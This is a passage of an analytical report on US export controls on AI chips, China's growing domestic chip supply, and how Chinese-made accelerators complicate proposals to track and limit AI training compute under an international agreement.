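Some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. Huawei's 384-chip system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. At half price, that electricity would cost about 15 per cent more than full-price electricity for Nvidia's system.

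Beijing has been more flexible about the H200. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip was not permitted. Later that month, Reuters reported that the government had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 of them. But Nvidia told investors in February that it had earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

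This looks like an attempt to let leading AI companies train their models while reserving other customers for Chinese chipmakers. It also means Huawei and Cambricon would not face open competition from Nvidia even if the United States lifted its controls.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies could avoid both governments' import restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. US law did not stop cloud companies from selling them computing time. In early November 2026, Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). In July, a White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

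The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the US if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers computing power provided to such companies' foreign subsidiaries. The bureau decides on licence applications case by case.

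Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. For the H200, this is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

A Chinese company can do useful work with 758 chips. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. With 758 chips, the same job would take

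$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{758 \times 24} \approx 153 \text{ days}$$

DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 chips in about two months. Training a model that needs ten times as much computing would take more than four years on 758 chips. The limit therefore allows experiments and smaller models but not the largest training runs.

Companies cannot get around it simply by spreading the chips over several buildings, because data centres that share their work over a network count as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected suppliers and use them for separate jobs, such as answering users' questions. But if it linked the chips to train one model, they might well count as a single data centre.

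The rule also applies to chips already abroad. An owner who bought them for European customers needs a licence before providing that much computing power to a Chinese company. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster say some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so data centres may challenge them.

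An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. It should be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, but it may be hard to enforce because the same chips can both run recommender systems and train language models.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts American companies that file reports. Foundries and packaging companies, including foreign ones, must generally presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted, and chip designers in China now have fewer ways to show that theirs is not. This could lead more Chinese designers to have their chips made by SMIC.

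### Moonshot, Z.AI and Congress

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the worst case, as Moonshot could keep some capacity below the limit and some suppliers may get licences.

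Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told the newspaper that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The delay is therefore poor evidence of the effect of chip controls alone.

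Z.AI has also tried to get more from the computing power it has. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three to four times as large.

The rule may also have affected the chip rental market. The Business Times reported that renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The 7 per cent fall could have other causes, but losing large customers would push the price down.

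In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Members had already proposed several separate bills. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The act would give BIS clear power over remote access itself, whereas the November rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved the same month, would let Congress block individual sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales.

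A law would be harder to reverse than the policy on the H20, which the government changed twice in four months.

### Who supplies China's AI chips?

The best market figures come from the research firm IDC, which counts shipments. The table lists IDC's counts separately from a forecast and from Huawei's own claim.

| Source | Period | Huawei | Cambricon | Nvidia | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
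| IDC | 2025 | 20% | 3% | 55% | Shipments |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | 28% | 5% | At most 67% | Shipments |
| Bernstein | Coming years | – | – | 8% | Forecast from early 2026 |
| Xu Zhijun, Huawei | September 2026 | More than Nvidia | – | Less than Huawei | Company's claim |

The 67 per cent is what remains after subtracting Huawei's and Cambricon's shares. It includes AMD, Alibaba, Baidu, Hygon and others as well as Nvidia, so Nvidia's own share was lower.

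Xu's claim may be true, but it would require a big change in a short time. For Nvidia's share to have been below 28 per cent in the first half of 2026, the other companies' share would have had to rise from about 22 per cent in 2025 to more than 39 per cent. Xu may have been describing a later period or counting only new orders.

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, and in October that it was zero. IDC's figure for the whole year is far higher, partly because Nvidia sold many H20s before April. Huang also had a reason to emphasise the loss, because he was trying to persuade the US government to loosen its controls.

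Shares of shipments are a poor measure of computing power. A 910C has more than five times the TPP of an H20, so Huawei's share of China's new computing power may have been larger than its share of chips. If Nvidia sells H200s instead, Huawei's share of computing power could be smaller than its share of chips.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

People have argued that US controls increase demand for Chinese chips almost since the controls began. A member of Congress sent the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a constituent's warning that the October 2022 rule would lead foreign products, including Chinese ones, to replace American ones. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared concerns about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it kept and widened the controls.

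Chinese chip designers have gained customers. Large internet companies had little reason to risk using an unfamiliar chip while they could buy Nvidia's best. The chip designers can spend the extra revenue on engineers and tape-outs.

Unpredictable controls may create even more demand for Chinese chips than strict ones. A company that bought servers for the H20 in early 2025 lost its supply in April, got permission to buy again in July and heard from Beijing in August that it should not. After that, a buyer might reasonably choose a slower Chinese chip even when Nvidia's is available.

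Chinese chipmakers' most valuable gain from the controls is probably feedback from customers' engineers, who can find compiler bugs that the government cannot find by subsidising chips. When DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025, Huawei's engineers were there to see what went wrong. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to try training on Huawei's chips.

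China was already trying to make its own chips before the US imposed the chip controls in October 2022. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and the ZTE ban and the restrictions on Huawei had already given companies reasons to avoid American suppliers. The controls can have caused only the progress since October 2022 that China would not have made without them, and nobody can measure that directly.

The controls also hurt some of the companies they are thought to have helped. Biren lost TSMC as its manufacturer before it could sell the BR100 in quantity, and being added to the Entity List left Cambricon short of manufacturing capacity.

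More demand increases output only if factories can meet it:

$$\text{chips sold} = \min(\text{demand},\ \text{supply})$$

Demand for Chinese AI chips now seems to exceed supply. High-bandwidth memory and SMIC's 7-nanometre wafers are scarce, and Huawei says it cannot meet demand. If Moonshot orders 20,000 Ascend 950s to replace 10,000 H200s it used to rent, Huawei may have to divert chips meant for another customer.

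Over several years, demand can raise supply because high prices fund new factories. The extra money helps less when manufacturers cannot buy the best machines, and Chinese toolmakers and memory makers had state support regardless of this demand.

The controls have also cost China a lot of computing power in the meantime. Nvidia made about 13 per cent of its revenue in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The same share of its expected output in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 23 million H100s, would be

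$$0.13 \times 23 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

This is more than three times Huawei's expected output of 880,000. Even if the controls were responsible for all of Huawei's production, it would not replace that many Nvidia chips. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies still get some Nvidia chips and would not necessarily buy the same share today. It also covers only one year. Accelerators become outdated within a few years, but a Chinese factory that has learned to make good ones keeps that ability.

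### Controls on chips and controls on machines

BIS wrote in the October 2022 rule that it restricted chipmaking machines to limit China's ability to produce advanced chips. Restricting chip sales pushes customers towards Huawei, but the equipment controls make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Chinese chipmakers would benefit most if the United States restricted Nvidia's sales but let SMIC buy any machine it wanted.

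The argument about guaranteed customers also applies to chipmaking machines, however. Chinese factories had little reason to try domestic machines while American ones were easy to get, but now they help improve the domestic ones.

Chinese toolmakers have gained far less of the market for lithography than for etching and film deposition. This suggests that controls speed up domestic production most when Chinese companies already have a product that is nearly good enough. SMIC can use a slightly worse etching machine and help improve it, but it cannot do that with an EUV machine that has not yet exposed a wafer.

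Equipment controls also work slowly, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has and can buy more before a new rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it did not delay the 2022 rule by six months partly because Chinese buyers could have used the time to get important machines. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei was still using up its stockpile two years later.

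The memory industry suggests that protection from foreign competition is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Chinese companies could always buy ordinary DRAM from Samsung and SK Hynix, yet CXMT became a large producer with the help of state money and former Samsung engineers. It has not yet managed to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, although the controls have guaranteed it customers since the end of 2024. Two years is a short time to develop such a product, however.

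### What would settle the question

Large sales of Nvidia's H200s in China would test the two views. If Chinese chipmakers lack customers, their orders and prices should fall soon afterwards. If they are short of wafers and memory, they should still sell almost everything they make. The test works only if Beijing lets companies choose freely between Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones.

The H20 provides some evidence of how US controls affect demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia sold it in large numbers during 2024, and Cambricon still made its first quarterly profit at the end of that year. Chinese chipmakers grew much faster after the H20 became hard to buy, which fits the view that controls help them. But they also had better software by then, and Chinese AI companies were spending more on all kinds of chips.

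Cambricon's large stockpile is harder to explain, because a company that could sell every finished chip would normally not hold so much. Supply is the problem if most of the stockpile is wafers and parts waiting for memory. But if it is finished accelerators that nobody has ordered, demand limits Cambricon's sales more than SMIC's production does. Sales in the first half of 2027 should show which explanation is right.

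The defect rate on SMIC's N+3 process would be the best evidence of whether extra orders speed up SMIC's learning, but SMIC does not publish it. If extra orders help, the rate should fall faster as SMIC makes more large AI dies, and each wafer should yield more working chips. If demand grows and the defect rate hardly changes, customers will pay higher prices for about the same number of accelerators.

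## What Chinese-made chips mean for tracking and limiting AI compute

Export controls restrict who can buy accelerators. Some AI policy researchers want governments to go further and agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train AI. To enforce such a limit, governments would have to know where the world's accelerators are. That is much easier while a few companies in the United States and allied countries make most of them. When China designs and makes its own, most of the proposed tracking tools work only if Beijing cooperates.

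### Why the proposals need a narrow supply chain

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. It argues that governments could track new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Nvidia designs most accelerators. Inspectors at these companies could record nearly every new accelerator before a customer received it.

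*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 model took, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared building. Eleven Ascend 910Cs would exceed the memory threshold.

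Some of the draft's practical advice doesn't suit Chinese chips well. It suggests monitoring EUV machines, but SMIC has none, and its DUV machines are also used to make phone chips. It suggests recognising accelerators partly by large amounts of HBM, but Huawei's Ascend 950PR may use memory closer to the kind in phones. The United States can also press TSMC to disclose its orders, but SMIC answers to Beijing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an "emerging domestic supply chain" but still consider monitoring chip production quite feasible.

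### Export licences and location checks

In practice, a company in Shanghai can buy a Huawei accelerator made by SMIC without an American export licence. Licensing affects such chips only indirectly, by limiting the machines and memory that Chinese factories can import.

The United States has more influence over the use of Chinese chips abroad than in China, because a data centre in Malaysia may take the threat of American penalties seriously, while one in Guizhou has little reason to. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, such rules can expose service providers as well as chip users to American penalties.

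Even for American chips, enforcement is difficult after delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that enforcing the conditions on Nvidia's H200 will depend on audits in China, where American leverage is "inherently limited".

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate a remote location check as one of the most effective methods available within about a year. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip can be at most this many kilometres away:

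$$d = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a smuggled chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner can only delay a reply, so they cannot make the chip appear closer than it is.

The location check depends on a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer the check from somewhere else. Nvidia can build the key and the software into its own chips, but only Huawei can do so for Ascend. The check would also be less useful for Ascend, since everyone already assumes that most Ascend chips are in China. Inspectors would want to know which building the chips are in, which would require trusted servers near Chinese data centres.

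Inspectors can also visit in person, but Avellar and Grunewald describe how people can deceive them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a data centre with fake servers with real-looking serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

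### On-chip mechanisms

Other proposals would build limits into the chip. In one design, small security blocks count down an allowance of operations and stop the chip when the allowance runs out, unless the owner gets a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is less than half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

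The blocks take up little space, but the two governments would have trouble trusting them. HiSilicon would design the blocks for Ascend, and American officials could not be sure it hadn't added a hidden way to switch them off. Chinese officials have the same worry about Nvidia, as the dispute over the H20 showed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests scanning the circuits of finished chips and comparing them with a published design, but lists this as an unsolved research problem.

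Devices outside the chip suit a divided supply chain better, because inspectors could add them to existing chips, whoever made them. Both governments could examine a network tap that records the data passing between accelerators, or a meter that measures their power use. A small computing centre that both sides trust could then repeat parts of the declared work and check that the results match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a similar combination of special hardware and a jointly verified data centre. But Beijing would have to let inspectors into Chinese data centres to install the devices, and engineers would probably have to adapt the taps to Huawei's own network links.

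### Registries and cloud reporting

Under the draft treaty, each country would list its chips and their serial numbers within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes following each chip from owner to owner and checking a random sample.

Random checks are surprisingly powerful. Suppose the owners have moved 5 per cent of the registered chips somewhere else. If inspectors pick 59 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips, the chance that all 59 are in place is

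$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$$

So they would discover the problem about 95 per cent of the time, regardless of the registry's size. But they can only pick serial numbers that are in the registry, so the method depends on the factory's chips being counted accurately.

Without Beijing's help, outsiders have to build a registry from sales records and leaks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China with no named owner. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

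Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill them. Ansari reports that software trained on power and network data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. The United States can demand such records from American companies, and its November 2026 rule on remote access requires foreign data centres to apply for licences to serve large Chinese customers. Huawei's cloud business in China reports to the Chinese government. If Moonshot stopped renting Nvidia chips in Europe and used Ascend chips in China instead, its training runs would no longer appear in any records the United States could ask for.

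### Inspecting SMIC and CXMT

Factory inspections could fill many of these gaps. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for new factories, inspecting existing ones, and checking that they make only approved chips or stay below an agreed number. The draft treaty would require tracking accelerators through memory production, chipmaking, testing, packaging and assembly, and halting production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

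China has few factories to inspect. Inspectors at SMIC would see the wafers of every company competing for its 7-nanometre-class process. For HBM, they could start with CXMT and XMC. This could change. SemiAnalysis says Huawei is building its own factories, and export controls do not cover all of them.

Satellite images can reveal a chip factory without anyone's permission, but not which chips it makes. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. A million Ascend 950s would take 31,000 to 69,000 of those wafers, or about 4 to 10 per cent, depending on the yield. The rest could be used to make phone processors or accelerators for other companies.

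Inspectors inside the factory would also have to check the reported yield, the share of dies that work. If 45 per cent of Ascend 950 dies worked and SMIC reported slightly less than 43 per cent, it could hide one working die in 20. Inspectors would therefore have to check that dies reported as faulty really were. The draft treaty addresses this by counting broken chips as working until inspectors have watched their destruction.

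Scher and colleagues point to a precedent for factory monitoring. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are far easier to smuggle out. Fifty thousand Ascend 950s need 100,000 dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the standard wafer thickness of 0.775 millimetres, they have a volume of

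$$100{,}000 \times 400 \times 0.775 = 31{,}000{,}000 \text{ mm}^3 = 31 \text{ litres}$$

The chips would fit in a large suitcase, so watching the factory gates would not be enough. China would have to let foreign inspectors see how SMIC runs its production lines. Officials in Beijing might reasonably fear that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to design better export controls.

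Under the draft, a surprise inspection also needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own sites. Both would still have their intelligence services, the main source of information that does not depend on consent. Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, but note that nobody knows how well this would work.

### If 5 per cent of a million chips went uncounted

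Suppose Chinese companies make a million accelerators in a year and inspectors miss 5 per cent of them. The missing 50,000 would be as many as Meituan reportedly used to train LongCat 2.0. How much they could train depends on several assumptions:

- One organisation gets all of them, along with the servers and network equipment to connect them.
- They are either Ascend 910Cs, which perform 0.78 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or Ascend 950s, which perform 0.5 × 10¹⁵.
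- Training uses 35 per cent of that speed on average, including interruptions.

The 910Cs would have as much computing power as about 39,000 H100s and the 950s as much as 25,000. In one day, the 910Cs could perform

$$50{,}000 \times 0.78 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. In 90 days they could perform about 10²⁶, enough to train DeepSeek's V3 about 32 times over.

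The table shows how long the missing chips would take to reach each of the proposed limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list. The middle limit comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which also proposes tracing chipmaking tools and components.

| Limit on one training run | 50,000 Ascend 910Cs | 50,000 Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues) | 20 hours | 32 hours |
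| 10²⁵ operations (*Toward a Global Regime*) | 8.5 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁷ operations (two other proposals) | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |

A 5 per cent error would make the strictest limit meaningless but might be tolerable under the loosest one. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Out of a million chips, that would leave 15,000 untracked, which could still perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three days if they were 910Cs.

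Even an estimate with a 5 per cent error would be far more accurate than today's. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four, partly because analysts treated foreign parts differently.

The organisation would still have to hide the cluster. Going by SemiAnalysis's figure for Huawei's 384-chip system, 50,000 910Cs would draw about 73 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, but only enough 910Cs to match the computing power of 5,400 H100s. A cluster of 910Cs is therefore easier to find than an H100 cluster with the same computing power.

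The owner could divide the chips among eight sites of about 9 megawatts each. Training one model across several sites is harder because the sites have to exchange data over long distances. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models. Training across eight large sites with dedicated cables would be much easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. They therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

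### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Some supporters of export controls think the controls allow more time to reach an agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, which suggests that China is still far behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also argues that Huawei is not becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia.

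But the time may run out before on-chip mechanisms are ready. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which would mean 2032 to 2034 if companies started now. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concedes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts.

Diplomats have not used the time for anything close to chip monitoring. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Letting inspectors into SMIC would require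 much more trust than either agreement.

Critics of the controls think that separate supply chains leave the United States with less information and less influence. TSMC's unwitting production for Huawei supports the point about information, because TSMC eventually noticed who the chips were for, and no foreign company would have seen the orders if they had gone to SMIC. But the secret orders also made it much harder to estimate what China could produce by itself, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm.

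The argument about influence is weaker. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has raised the idea of getting China "addicted" to American technology. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H20, the speakers asked how dependent China would be willing to become. Beijing has tried to discourage purchases of the H20, which suggests it wants to limit its dependence even when the chips are available. Selling more Nvidia chips might slow the separation of the two supply chains, but it would also give Chinese companies more computing power that a future agreement would have to limit.

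Others would accept that China has its own supply chain and monitor it under a treaty. The small number of factories makes this technically plausible, but China would surely demand the same access to factories and data centres on the American side. China would also have more to fear from errors in counting chips. Five per cent of American production in 2026 would be about 344,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's entire output. Beijing could therefore suspect a secret programme larger than China's whole industry because of an error that American negotiators consider small.

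If China joined a treaty, Chinese companies might in return regain access to Nvidia's best chips, because the draft would normally let members buy accelerators from each other. The United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines, because a country might build chip factories while a member and then leave.

### Why no treaty can count or recall expertise

Inspectors can count, lock up or destroy accelerators, but they cannot track what engineers know about raising the yield on a 7-nanometre line, and a government that signs a treaty cannot hand that knowledge over.

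The draft treaty would still try to limit expertise, by restricting research on better AI chips and ways to make them, and by tracking people who had worked on restricted subjects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, while the main chip companies employ about a million people, including 208,000 at Huawei and 20,000 at SMIC. They suggest monitoring chip companies instead of individuals, since a small group could not build a chip factory alone. They also point to an international centre founded in 1994, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their knowledge.

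Chip engineers would stay in practice even without such a programme. If a treaty banned accelerators but allowed phone processors, SMIC's engineers could keep improving the yield of N+3 by making phone processors, and they would need that process to make accelerators if China ever left the agreement.

In that case, China could start again quickly. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity, 60,000 wafers a month, it could start enough wafers for a million Ascend 950s in about two to five weeks. The wafers would take months to finish, and a memory shortage could cause a longer delay. A limit on chips alone might therefore last little more than a year after China decided to ignore it.

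Closing the factories would give more time. Scher and colleagues think a country without chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to rebuild. Experienced engineers could probably do it faster, since they would already know which methods worked. But they would still need machines and time to adjust them. CXMT needed both even though, according to prosecutors, it had Samsung's recipe.

Expertise in AI software shortens the life of a limit in another way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 50,000 chips would take

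$$\frac{50{,}000}{3^3} \approx 1{,}850$$

An agreement would have to lower its limits every year or also restrict research on algorithms, which the draft treaty proposes to do. Inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. A cluster of 1,850 Ascend 910Cs would draw less than 3 megawatts, well below what the satellite test could detect.
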